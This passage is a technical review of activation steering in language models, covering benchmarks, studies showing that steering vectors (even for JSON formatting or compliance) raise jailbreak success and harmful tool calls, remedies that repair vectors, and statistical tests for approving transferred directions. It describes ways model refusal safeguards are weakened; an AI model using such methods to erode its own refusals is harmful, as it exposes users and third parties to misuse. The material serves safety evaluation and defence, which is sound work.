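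SteerScope takes its judging method from AxBench, an earlier steering benchmark for which five people each rated 30 steered responses. The judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with the human ratings, and the correlation between people was 0.57. This suggests that the judge was about as reliable as a person, but both may still be too unreliable to detect a small change in a few responses.

Judge error also makes real effects look smaller. Suppose a judge detects 80% of refusals and mistakes 5% of other responses for refusals. If steering raises the true refusal rate from 40% to 80%, the measured rate rises from 35% to 65%, which is 30 points instead of 40. The measured effects of the native and transferred directions would shrink by the same proportion if the judge had the same error rates on both. If one direction made refusals vaguer and so harder to recognise, the comparison would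 be biased. Researchers should therefore have people rate samples of text steered with each direction, not only unsteered text.

### What summary scores can hide

SteerScope has 15 metrics: one for the intended effect, 11 for side effects, one for use in other languages and two for how much a method depends on its training data. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* applied them to 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning for comparison, in two Gemma-2 models. The composite score is the average loss across the 11 side-effect metrics, with each loss expressed as a share of its metric's range.

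In both models, any activation steering method with a stronger intended effect than prompting also had a worse composite score. For the prompting method, a language model wrote a short instruction for each concept. One learned method, which adjusts its steering strength at every token, raised the presence of the intended concept by 1.20 and 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2. Its composite losses were 0.11 and 0.12, or about a tenth of each metric's range on average.

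The result did not depend on weighting the metrics equally. The researchers drew a million random sets of weights, and in more than 99.8% of them no other method beat prompting on both measures. With weights concentrated on a few metrics, the figures were 89% and 92%. A developer should therefore compare a transferred direction with a simple instruction to the recipient as well as with the native direction. But the researchers steered models to mention particular concepts, so the result may not hold for refusal.

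Composite scores can hide the side effect that matters most. If successful jailbreaks rise by 33 points and the other ten metrics stay the same, SteerScope's composite is only 0.03. Methods also ranked differently depending on the metric, and false refusals correlated weakly or negatively with most other metrics.

Siu and colleagues use a different summary score. Their benchmark covers nine aspects of safety with 18 datasets, and they tested five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They steered each model to remove refusals, reduce two kinds of false statements or reduce two kinds of bias. They then measured every other aspect and combined the changes into a score for entanglement:

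entanglement = √(average of the squared changes)

Squaring the changes stops gains and losses from cancelling out, but it counts an improvement as a side effect with the same weight as an equally large loss. The table shows three invented sets of changes on 16 tests.

| Changes on 16 tests | Average loss | Entanglement | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One falls by 40 points, the rest stay the same | 2.5 | 10 | 40 |
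| All fall by 10 points | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Eight fall by 10 points and eight rise by 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

All three have the same entanglement, but the first could be a collapse in safety and the last could be a mixture of minor changes.

Siu and colleagues found that social behaviours such as flattery and prolonging conversations were the most vulnerable, with losses of up to 76%. Removing refusals lowered scores for commonsense morality by up to 26% in some models and had almost no effect in others. Steering against false statements shifted political views by up to 25% to the right or 28% to the left, depending on the model. Reasoning changed by less than 2% on average in every case, so a panel of only reasoning tests would have missed nearly all of these side effects.

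The stable reasoning scores may partly reflect how the researchers chose the layer and dose. They discarded any combination that substantially changed the model's next-token predictions on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled.

Two methods for making Llama-3.1-8B invent fewer facts both worked, but as a side effect one made the model contradict supplied text less often and the other made it do so more often. A transferred direction may therefore match the native direction's intended effect without matching its side effects.

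The benchmark also tested only removing refusals, because Siu and colleagues expected that adding the refusal direction would make models refuse everything. Transferred safety directions are usually meant to increase refusal, so their side effects may differ.

Even a score for a single behaviour can hide a side effect. Raedler and colleagues found that total bias scores hid the suppression of unrelated outputs in their fine-tuned models. Suppose, for example, that a model gives 40 stereotyped answers, 30 that contradict the stereotype and 30 unrelated ones. If the bias score is the stereotyped share of the first two groups, it is 57%. Steering then turns 20 of the unrelated answers into ones that contradict the stereotype. The score falls to 44%, although the model gives as many stereotyped answers as before. Reporting the count for each kind of answer would reveal the drop in unrelated answers.

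### The threefold rule

Vennemeyer and colleagues used a simple rule to decide whether steering was selective. They divided the change in the intended behaviour by the largest change in either of the other two:

ratio = intended change / max(1 point, largest side effect)

The minimum of 1 point stops the ratio from becoming very large when the measured side effect is close to zero. Steering at a layer counted as selective if the intended change was at least 3 percentage points and the ratio was at least 3. The table gives the average changes over all layers, in percentage points, and the share of layers where steering was selective.

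| Model | Steered behaviour | Intended change | Largest side effect | Layers that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 | 54% |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 | 31% |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 | 17% |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 | 11% |
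| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 | 63% |

Every direction passed at some layers, but most passed at fewer than half. Developers should therefore run this test on a transferred direction at the layer where they plan to use it.

The rule permits large side effects if the intended effect is large enough. Praise steering in Llama had the highest pass rate in the table but also the largest average side effect, at 7.9 points. Few developers would accept a fall of that size in refusals of harmful requests just because praise had changed five times as much.

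Poor judging can also make a direction look more selective than it is. Suppose steering changes the intended behaviour by 12 points and another behaviour by 6, a true ratio of 2. If the judge detects 95% of the first change but only 40% of the second, the measured changes are 11.4 and 2.4 points. Their ratio is 4.75, which is high enough for the direction to pass the selectivity test.

Broad panels, by contrast, usually overstate the largest side effect, because it is selected from many noisy measurements. If a direction has no side effects and each of 66 measured changes has a standard error of 1 point, the largest measured change will still average about 2.6 points. The intended effect would then have to be nearly 8 points to pass. As with choosing a dose, measuring the selected effect again on new prompts corrects this.

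## Finding and reducing losses of safety

A steering direction can pass an ordinary behaviour panel and still make a model easier to misuse. Average scores on plain requests miss rare failures and those that occur only under adversarial prompts such as jailbreaks. Several studies from 2026 measured such losses of safety, and some tested ways to reduce them. Nearly all the studies used native directions.

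### What plain requests miss

Suppose steering makes a model comply fully with one in 100 harmful requests that it used to refuse. On a four-point scale of refusal, the average falls by 0.03 points, well below the roughly 0.1 points that Ong and colleagues could detect. Counting failures is more sensitive, but a sample of 100 requests would still have a 37% chance of containing no failures. A developer needs about 300 requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

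Adversarial prompts can expose a loss that no number of plain requests would reveal. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, describe refusal as a threshold on an internal score, w · h, where h is the activation and w separates harmful from harmless requests. Steering replaces h with h + αv, so it changes the score of every request by the same amount:

change in score = α(w · v)

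Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 5. Plain harmful requests score about 9, the same requests inside adversarial prompts score about 6, and harmless requests that merely sound dangerous score about 5.5. A vector that lowers every score by 1.5 brings the harmless requests down to 4, so the model stops refusing them. Plain harmful requests still score 7.5, and the model keeps refusing them. But the adversarial versions fall to 4.5, and the model answers them. A test that used only plain harmful requests would miss this loss of safety.

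The threshold is a simplification, since later layers can respond differently to the same push on different requests. But it has some support from Xiong and colleagues, who could tell harmful from harmless requests in Llama-3-8B with a linear classifier at every layer.

### Testing vectors that reduce needless refusals

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, by Goyal and Daumé, tests for this pattern directly. They divide selectivity, which they call "specificity", into three parts:

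- General: the model stays fluent and keeps its unrelated abilities.
- Control: it keeps behaviours closely related to the target.
- Robustness: it keeps those related behaviours when the prompts change, for example under adversarial prompts.

Their main case is over-refusal, where a model refuses a harmless request, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play, because it sounds dangerous. They built vectors to reduce over-refusal from 256 training examples in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They compared five methods, including the difference of means.

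The general tests covered exam questions, grade-school mathematics and fluency. The control test used plain harmful requests, and a classifier scored how safe the responses were. The robustness test combined each of 100 harmful requests with each of 25 known adversarial prompts, for a total of 2,500 test cases. The table shows the results for difference-of-means vectors, before and after steering.

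| Model | Borderline harmless requests answered | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety under adversarial prompts | Change in exam accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% | −7 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% | −3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% | +1 point |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% | 0 |

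Safety under adversarial prompts fell in all 20 combinations of model and method, by 5 to 30 percentage points. Goyal and Daumé also describe these losses as relative declines, so their "35%-55% drop" for Llama-3.1-8B is a loss of 19 to 30 points. General abilities fell significantly in only one combination. Safety on plain harmful requests, the easier of the two safety tests, fell significantly in four combinations, by 7 to 10 points.

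The contrast between plain and adversarial requests is partly due to how Goyal and Daumé chose how strongly and where to steer. They picked settings that made the model answer borderline requests while still refusing plain harmful ones. This protected refusal of plain harmful requests but not refusal under adversarial prompts. A developer could also use adversarial prompts when choosing the settings, though Goyal and Daumé warn that the gain may not extend to new kinds of attack.

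In a two-dimensional projection of one layer's activations from these experiments, harmful requests inside adversarial prompts lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful requests did. This fits the threshold picture, although the projection discards most of the information in the activations.

The same weakness appeared in a behaviour unrelated to refusal. Goyal and Daumé steered models to trust a supplied text when it contradicted what they had learned in training. Without a text, steering mostly left the models' accuracy about the same. But when they were given a text on a related topic that did not contain the answer, accuracy fell by 10 to 25 points in every combination. With the difference-of-means vector, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 25% to 4%. Every behaviour a developer wants to preserve therefore needs a test under difficult conditions.

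The 2,500 adversarial cases combine only 100 requests with 25 adversarial prompts, so they provide less evidence than 2,500 independent cases would. A developer comparing a native direction with a transferred one should test both on the same cases and calculate the margin of error by resampling whole requests and whole adversarial prompts.

### Auditing vectors built from harmless data

A vector against over-refusal acts on refusal by design, so some loss of safety is unsurprising. Xiong and colleagues audited vectors with more benign purposes in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B, three older models. One vector made the model more compliant and came from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with a compliant and a refusing reply. The other made the model write in JSON, a structured data format, and came from 400 questions with and without a request for JSON.

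The JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON outputs by 6 to 13 points, and the compliance vector cut refusals of harmless requests in Gemma from 18% to 1%. But on a test set of 400 plain harmful requests, both vectors also made all three models more likely to answer. The compliance vector raised the share of harmful answers from 2% to 38.5% in Llama-3-8B, and the JSON vector raised it from 0% to 11.5% in Llama-2-7B.

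Automated adversarial testing widened the gap between the steered and unsteered models. One testing tool succeeded on 77% of requests against the unsteered Llama-2-7B, 89% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector. Two other tools also succeeded more often after steering, but Xiong and colleagues ran them on only 50 requests, so the smallest increase, from 10% to 14%, is a difference of two requests.

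The compliance results may overstate what a cautious developer would see, because Xiong and colleagues chose the dose for high answer quality on harmless requests and a low refusal rate on a sample of harmful ones. Their JSON vector is better evidence of an accidental loss of safety, because they calculated its dose from the activations with a formula.

The measured size of the loss also depends on which automatic judge is used. On a second set of harmful requests, compliance steering lowered Llama-3-8B's refusal rate from 25% to 11% according to one judge, a fall of 14 points, and from 86% to 30% according to another, a fall of 56 points.

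Xiong and colleagues trace much of the effect to the start of the response. On harmful requests, steering changed the next-token probabilities most in the first few tokens, where a model typically begins either a refusal or an answer, which later tokens then continue. A formatting vector can therefore weaken refusal just by making the model open with a bracket instead of an apology.

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* reports a broader audit of six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The vectors targeted traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. The tests used 100 harmful requests, both plain and with two simple adversarial templates. Depending on the trait and the model, steering raised the share of successful attacks by as much as 57 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 50. On plain requests, the changes were typically below 15 points.

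A trait's name poorly predicted how steering towards it would affect safety. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally helped attacks, as one might expect, but steering towards coordination with other AI systems made them less successful. The vector's cosine similarity to the model's refusal direction was a much better predictor. For one adversarial template, the correlation between this similarity and the change in attack success was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models, but 0.15 in the smallest. Judging by the reported p-values, each correlation used only about nine vectors.

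A drop in successful attacks can also come with more refusals of harmless requests. A vector for opposing LGBTQ rights, for example, happened to point partly along the refusal direction. It made attacks less successful but sharply increased these refusals.

Random directions can also weaken refusal, according to earlier work that Xiong and colleagues cite. This is another reason to run the random vectors on the whole panel.

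### Measuring actions as well as words

Tests of refusal usually examine the model's text, but an agent can also call tools that change records, process applications or publish content. *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that a model can refuse a request in words and make the prohibited tool call in the same response. The paper therefore counts a response as a violation if it proposes a valid call that advances the harmful request, regardless of the accompanying text. The call must also change something or have consequences outside the conversation, so looking up harmless information doesn't count.

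They also transferred directions between models of different sizes. No other safety study here tested transferred directions. In each smaller model, they weighted the activation for each request by how often the model had committed a violation on it, compared with the average. The sum of the weighted activations is a direction that points from safe behaviour towards violations. Subtracting it should lead to fewer harmful calls, and adding it should lead to more.

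Bonás and colleagues then converted the direction for a larger model of the same family, using a linear map fitted on 1,024 harmless tool-use prompts. They reduced both models' activations to 256 principal components, linked the components by ridge regression, and scaled the converted direction to length 1. They chose the dose separately for each recipient, ruling out any dose that lowered accuracy on harmless tool tasks by more than 5 points in a small preliminary test.

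The main test used 40 scenarios in five languages, with four responses each, or 800 responses per condition. The researchers included an instruction to refuse harmful requests when adding the direction but not when subtracting it. The last column gives the change in accuracy on 914 harmless tasks that require a tool.

| Recipient | Direction | Harmful calls, unsteered | Harmful calls, steered | Harmless tool tasks |
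|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | Subtracted | 18.6% | 10.9% | −0.8 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Subtracted | 48.4% | 13.0% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Added | 0.0% | 76.0% | −2.2 points |
| Ministral-3-14B | Added | 0.8% | 4.4% | +0.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Added | 4.4% | 31.9% | +0.1 points |

The Qwen result shows most clearly that ordinary panels can miss a loss of safety. A test of harmless tool use would have shown a loss of about 2 points, while harmful calls rose from none to three-quarters of responses. In one scenario, the unsteered Ministral model refused to screen out job candidates from public schools and poor neighbourhoods, but the steered model proposed a tool call that would screen them out.

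Subtracting the direction looks promising as a safety measure, since it removed nearly three-quarters of harmful calls in Llama-3.1-70B with no measured loss of harmless tool use. But the harmless tasks were all in English, so the effect on harmless tool use in the other four languages is unknown. The harmful calls were also only proposed, not executed. Bonás and colleagues tested executed calls in simulated environments, but only with the native directions in the smaller models. One of these directions cut the share of unsafe runs in Llama-3.1-8B from 59.5% to 41.5%.

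Adding the transferred directions raised harmful calls more than adding the recipients' native directions in Qwen, but less in Ministral and Llama. The increases were 76.0 points with the transferred direction and 0.9 with the native one in Qwen, 3.6 and 7.4 in Ministral, and 27.5 and 76.8 in Llama. Recovery, the transferred effect as a percentage of the native effect, would be about 8,600%, 49% and 36%, respectively. These ratios mean little because the researchers chose each dose separately, and the native dose in Llama was twice the transferred one.

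In Llama-3.1-70B, the increase in harmful calls can't be credited to what the violation labels captured. The real transferred direction raised harmful calls by 27.5 points, but a direction built from the same kind of data with shuffled labels raised them by 46.5. Random vectors changed the rate by at most 1.6 points in any recipient, which alone would suggest high specificity. Shuffled labels are a stricter control here because the resulting direction is still built from activations on harmful requests.

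The directions may also represent tool calling in general. When Bonás and colleagues replaced the violation labels in the smaller models with labels for any tool call, the resulting directions had cosine similarities above 0.99 to the originals. Even so, with its native direction subtracted, Llama-3.1-8B still called a tool in 903 of the 914 harmless tasks, compared with 911 without steering.

Harmful calls were difficult to judge. Two language models that reviewed all 952 candidate calls from Llama-3.1-70B disagreed on 59% of them. The reduction from subtracting the direction ranged from 12 to 39 points depending on the judge, and no human checked the labels.

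### Adding safety examples to the training data

Developers can try to prevent a loss of safety when they build the steering direction. Xiong and colleagues rebuilt their compliance vector from 50 harmless instructions paired with compliant replies and 50 harmful requests paired with refusals. They tested the rebuilt vector only in Llama-3-8B.

| Vector | Harmless requests refused | Harmful answers, plain requests | Harmful answers, adversarial testing |
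|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 4% | 73% |
| Compliance | 0% | 36% | 93% |
| Compliance with safety examples | 1% | 5% | 76% |

The new vector removed nearly all of the added risk, but it is much less clear whether it kept the intended effect. The unsteered model refused only two of the 100 harmless requests, and the new vector prevented one of those refusals, so a vector that did almost nothing could have produced the same results.

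Goyal and Daumé found no such protection. The training examples for the vectors in the table above included harmful requests and refusals, and they built a second set of vectors without those examples. Averaged over the four models, difference-of-means vectors lowered safety under adversarial prompts by 18.8 points when built with the safety examples and by 17.5 points when built without them. The two versions also had similar intended effects.

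These results conflict, but the studies differ in their models, their methods for building vectors and the room for improvement on harmless requests. Goyal and Daumé's result is more informative because their vectors clearly worked. Gains from this remedy will probably be limited too, because the same vector acts on every request. Safety examples can change its direction, but it still cannot push harmful requests one way and harmless ones the other.

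Goyal and Daumé also tested a method that removes part of the true refusal direction from the over-refusal vector. Its average safety loss under adversarial prompts was 14 points, smaller than with the difference of means but still substantial.

### Removing the part that harms safety

Another remedy is to repair a finished vector. If r is the model's refusal direction at length 1, subtracting v's component along r leaves a vector perpendicular to it:

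v′ = v − (v · r)r

For example, if r is (1, 0) and v is (−0.6, 0.8), v pushes against refusal, but the repaired vector, (0, 0.8), does not. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, this repair reduced the average change in attack success by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. A single refusal direction probably doesn't capture everything in the model that supports refusal, and later layers can also turn what remains of the vector into a change in refusal.

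Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, use the same subtraction but learn which direction to remove. They call their method CAST, an abbreviation that also belongs to the unrelated method from which Xiong and colleagues adapted their compliance vector. It searches for the direction r that minimises

L_safety, subject to L_effect ≤ ε_e and L_refusal ≤ ε_f

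L_safety measures how much steering lowers the probability of refusal words, such as "cannot", on harmful requests. L_effect measures how much the model's outputs under the repaired vector differ from its outputs under the original vector on prompts about the intended behaviour. L_refusal measures any added tendency to refuse harmless requests. The limits ε_e and ε_f set how much change is acceptable. During the search, the weight on a limit rises while the vector exceeds that limit and falls once it no longer does.

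Li and Kasneci tested vectors for three traits: accepting correction, seeking power and self-awareness. They measured attack success on plain requests and on six kinds of adversarial prompt, three of which the search had not used. The table gives the average success rates and the share of the original intended effect that the repaired vectors kept.

| Model | Unsteered | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed | Intended effect kept |
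|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% | 105% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% | 113% |

The worst combination of trait and attack also improved, from 51% to 8% in Llama and from 60% to 20% in Qwen2.5-14B. Averaged over the traits, attack success with the repaired vectors was at most 4.6 percentage points above the unsteered rate in every combination of model, dose and attack.

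The repairs had moderate drawbacks. In Qwen2.5-14B, the repaired vectors kept only about 75% of the effect when steering towards a trait. Refusals of ordinary harmless requests did not increase noticeably. Llama refused harmless requests that sound dangerous up to 4.2 points more often than with the original vectors, but never more than 3.2 points more often than without steering. In a test with one Llama vector, dropping both limits from the search raised false refusals by 50 points and made the intended effect negative.

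Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful part of a vector is largely separable from the useful part. Their attack success rates support a weaker claim, because removing a learned direction can also add a push towards refusal. Suppose the first number in an activation tracks the intended behaviour and the second tracks refusal. The vector (1, 0) has no effect on refusal. Removing its component along (0.6, −0.8) gives (0.64, 0.48), which pushes towards refusal. Such a push could explain why attack success in the two Qwen models fell below the unsteered rate, which would not happen if the method only removed damage. The result may be equally useful to a developer, but it makes testing for false refusals more important.

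### Replacing a layer

*STR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the feed-forward block at the steering layer with a transcoder, a wider network in which only a few internal features are active at a time. The method for finding the steering vector stays the same. Separating the features should make it easier to change one behaviour without disturbing others.

They train the transcoder together with a temporary steering vector while the rest of the model stays fixed. The training has three goals:

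1. The temporary vector should strengthen the intended behaviour.
2. With that vector switched on, responses to harmful requests should match those of the original unsteered model.
3. With steering switched off, all responses should match those of the original model.

The researchers then froze the transcoder, discarded the temporary vector and fitted an ordinary steering vector to the transcoder's features. The intended behaviour was willingness to accept correction, which they measured as the probability of choosing the matching answer to multiple-choice questions. For the safety test, they pooled 1,073 harmful requests from three datasets not used in training. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded before and after the replacement, all at the same nominal dose.

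| Model | Unsteered original | Difference-of-means vector | Trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 11.44% | 45.85% → 14.49% | 42.46% → 14.42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.16% | 25.82% → 14.41% | 20.37% → 15.36% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10.92% | 32.77% → 12.29% | 34.97% → 12.91% |

The replacement mostly preserved the intended effect. With the trained vector, the score for accepting correction was almost unchanged in Gemma-3-4B (79.7% before and 79.6% after) and rose from 74.1% to 84.7% in Llama. With the difference-of-means vector, the score fell by just under one percentage point in both models. Yu and colleagues also tested the replacement on a method that already includes a safety objective. It helped in both Gemma models, but in Llama the fall in attack success, from 17.4% to 16.5%, was within the margin of error.

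This remedy takes the most work for a developer. A vector has a few thousand numbers and is easy to switch off, whereas STR alters the model itself and requires training on the intended behaviour, on harmful requests and on general text. STR also has side effects. The training was meant to leave the unsteered model unchanged, but in Gemma-3-12B it raised the score for accepting correction from 73.2% to 78.2% with steering switched off, nearly half of the total gain with the trained vector.

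The safety results are also limited to one intended behaviour, one dose and plain harmful requests. Because Yu and colleagues did not use adversarial rewriting, their table does not show whether the protection would hold under the conditions where Goyal and Daumé found the largest losses.

### Using the remedies on transferred directions

All three remedies were tested only on native directions. PRISM used transferred directions, but it tested a direction for harmful tool calls rather than a way to repair other directions.

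A developer would apply the first remedy in the reference model, where they build the direction. The safety examples would then reflect how the reference model represents harm, and the recipient could respond differently. The vector should be repaired after conversion, because a linear map doesn't generally keep perpendicular vectors perpendicular. Suppose the refusal direction in the reference model is (1, 0), and the repaired vector is (0, 1). A linear map could leave (1, 0) unchanged but turn (0, 1) into (−0.5, 1), which pushes against refusal again.

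Li and Kasneci's search needs only the recipient's outputs, so it could run unchanged on a converted vector. STR would need a new map because it steers in the transcoder's features, and a map fitted to the recipient's ordinary activations would produce a vector for the wrong space.

When a direction is meant to increase refusal, the likely safety failure is instead that the recipient refuses harmless requests, or calls a prohibited tool while refusing in words. The two methods that train on the recipient's outputs would need new objectives that penalise these failures.

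After any remedy, the developer has to run the whole panel again, including the dose series and the controls. Repairing a vector changes its direction, which may change its effects on behaviours outside the repair's objectives. If the repair has weakened the intended effect, the developer may also have to raise the dose to a level where nobody has measured the side effects. With STR, the developer must also measure the unsteered model again, because replacing a layer changes the baseline for every comparison.

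## Deciding whether a transferred direction is precise enough to use

An invented case runs through this section. A company's assistant answers customers' questions, and can look up and export their records. In a test of 1,000 harmful requests, it complies with 50% when nobody steers it. At one dose, a native direction cuts harmful compliance by 40 points, a transferred direction by 36 and the best control direction by 3. Two ratios describe the result:

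recovery = 36 / 40 = 90%

share beyond the control = (36 − 3) / 36 = 92%

The transferred direction has nearly as much effect as the native one, and little of that effect comes from general disturbance. But neither ratio measures side effects, and even with 90% recovery, the transferred direction leaves harmful compliance at 14%, compared with 10% for the native one, which is 40% more harmful answers. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) gives a similar warning that an existing drug's large effect doesn't make it acceptable for patients to lose a large part of it.

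### Setting limits before testing

Before any tests, the developer writes down four limits:

- Harmful compliance must fall by at least 20 points.
- No control direction may have more than a fifth of the tested direction's effect.
- Wrongful refusals, meaning refusals of harmless requests, must rise by less than 3 points.
- Under adversarial prompts, the assistant must export customer records in fewer than 1% of attempts.

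A developer who has already seen a 5-point rise in wrongful refusals can easily find reasons why 6 points would be acceptable. The EMA strongly discourages setting or changing a limit after the results are known, because it is hard to show convincingly that the data did not influence the choice.

A limit should depend on the consequences of exceeding it. If the assistant receives 10,000 harmless requests a day and staff can deal with 300 extra complaints, the limit is 3 percentage points. According to *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a practical criterion like this is easier to defend than a round number.

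Some studies of language models use a limit of 2 points. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which compares safety scores when a model runs inside different agent software, chose 2 points as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy, and repeated the analysis with limits of 1, 3 and 5 points. But the same limit can allow a large or small relative change, depending on the model's starting rate. A 3-point rise more than doubles wrongful refusals if they start at 2%, but is a small change if they start at 30%.

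The number of test prompts also determines how strict a limit a developer can check. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) notes that its own 2-point limit is the smallest that its comparisons could resolve. A developer with too few prompts to check a limit should run more tests rather than loosen it. EMA advises researchers not to choose an arbitrary limit just so that a trial of feasible size can meet it, and says they should instead acknowledge that they cannot show what they set out to show. It also does not accept a looser limit in exchange for benefits that researchers only expect. Similarly, a developer should not allow more wrongful refusals in the hope that transfer will save work.

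Among the studies of transferred directions, Bonás and colleagues came closest to this practice by setting a 5-point limit on lost accuracy in harmless tool tasks. The largest loss in their final tests was 2.8 points. But they compared the limit with the measured loss, which sampling error can make smaller than the true loss.

### Why "no significant change" does not show safety

A result is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce it. Small tests often miss real effects, so a non-significant result may mean only that the test was too small.

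*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. With that number, the trial had a 5% chance of detecting the difference they considered worthwhile, if it existed. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their data were compatible with a difference of up to 20 percentage points in cure rates.

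The assistant's developer could make the same mistake when testing a lower dose on 200 harmless requests. Suppose the assistant refuses five that it used to answer and answers one that it used to refuse. Its refusal rate rises by 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 4.4. The change is not significant because the interval includes zero, but the true rise could still be well above the 3-point limit.

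### How a non-inferiority test works

A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the harm is unacceptable and requires the data to rule this out. For a side effect, the two hypotheses are:

H₀: added harm ≥ limit

H₁: added harm < limit

The direction passes if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the added harm is below the limit. If the true added harm is exactly at the limit, the direction has a 2.5% chance of passing.

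The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the US drug regulator, uses this method to compare a new drug's benefit with that of an established one. It does not cover safety. EMA defines a drug's safety as non-inferior when the drug does not increase the risk of a side effect by an unacceptably large amount.

For wrongful refusals, the developer runs the same n harmless requests with and without steering. If b is the number that the assistant refuses only with steering, and c the number that it refuses only without steering, then:

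rise = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

upper bound = rise + 1.96 × standard error

The table applies these formulas to the invented case, with a limit of 3 points.

| Test | n | b | c | Rise | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original dose | 1,000 | 60 | 10 | 5.0 points | 3.4 to 6.6 | Fails |
| Lower dose, small test | 200 | 5 | 1 | 2.0 points | −0.4 to 4.4 | Fails |
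| Lower dose, full test | 1,000 | 23 | 5 | 1.8 points | 0.8 to 2.8 | Passes |

At the original dose, the whole interval is above the limit, so the direction causes too many wrongful refusals. The small test at the lower dose fails for lack of data. The full test shows a statistically significant rise in refusals but still passes, because even the interval's upper bound of 2.8 points is within the limit. *Safety Under Scaffolding* reports a similar real case, in which running models in the ReAct agent format produced a statistically significant change in safety scores of less than 2 points.

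*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) is a proposed, so far untested procedure for approving AI systems. Under its terms, the claim that the rise stays below 3 points is "refuted" at the original dose, "unresolved" after the small test and "supported" after the full one. The procedure never counts an unresolved claim as evidence of safety.

The net rise in refusals can hide changes for individual users. It subtracts the five requests that the assistant no longer refuses from the 23 that it now rejects, although those five don't help the 23 customers. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which compares models before and after compression, also reports the harmful flip rate, b / n, which counts only the new rejections. At the lower dose, that rate is 2.3%.

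A transferred direction should be compared with the unsteered model. If the native direction already causes too many wrongful refusals, a transferred direction could do no worse and still cause too many.

The benefit has to pass a similar test, with the lower end of its interval above the required minimum. At the lower dose, the transferred direction cuts harmful compliance by 24 points. If the assistant refuses 250 requests it used to comply with and complies with 10 it used to refuse, the interval runs from 21 to 27 points, which is above the 20-point minimum. The best control cuts compliance by 2 points, well under a fifth of the effect.

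Testing the lower dose gives the direction a second chance to pass by luck, so the developer should run the full test on new prompts. Checking several limits does not make a lucky pass more likely, because the direction has to meet all of them, but it does make a false rejection more likely. If the true rise in refusals is 1.8 points, the direction will pass a test with 1,000 requests only about 63% of the time. Using about 1,500 requests would raise this to 80%.

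### Tests that cannot detect harm

Carelessness usually makes it harder for an experiment to show that something works, but it can help a harmful direction pass a non-inferiority test, because noise and insensitive measurements can make two conditions look alike. The European Medicines Agency therefore expects researchers to show that a trial could have detected a difference.

Researchers can check whether a test is sensitive enough to detect a side effect by also running it on an unsteered model and on a model steered with a direction known to cause that effect. For example, if the native refusal direction at a high dose does not raise the measured rate of wrongful refusals, the test is too insensitive to show that the transferred direction does not raise it. Drug researchers would ideally use a placebo group for the same check, but withholding an effective treatment is often unethical.

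### What a test with no failures shows

For rare but serious failures, the developer may see none at all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* uses for early medical trials:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With more than 30 trials, this bound is close to 3 / n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who reported operations without complications. If there are no failures in 300 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Srivastava gives the exact numbers as 299 and 2,995.

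The rule has a 5% chance of error, twice that of the non-inferiority test above. Matching the test's 2.5% means replacing the 3 with 3.7, so a 1% bound requires about 370 trials.

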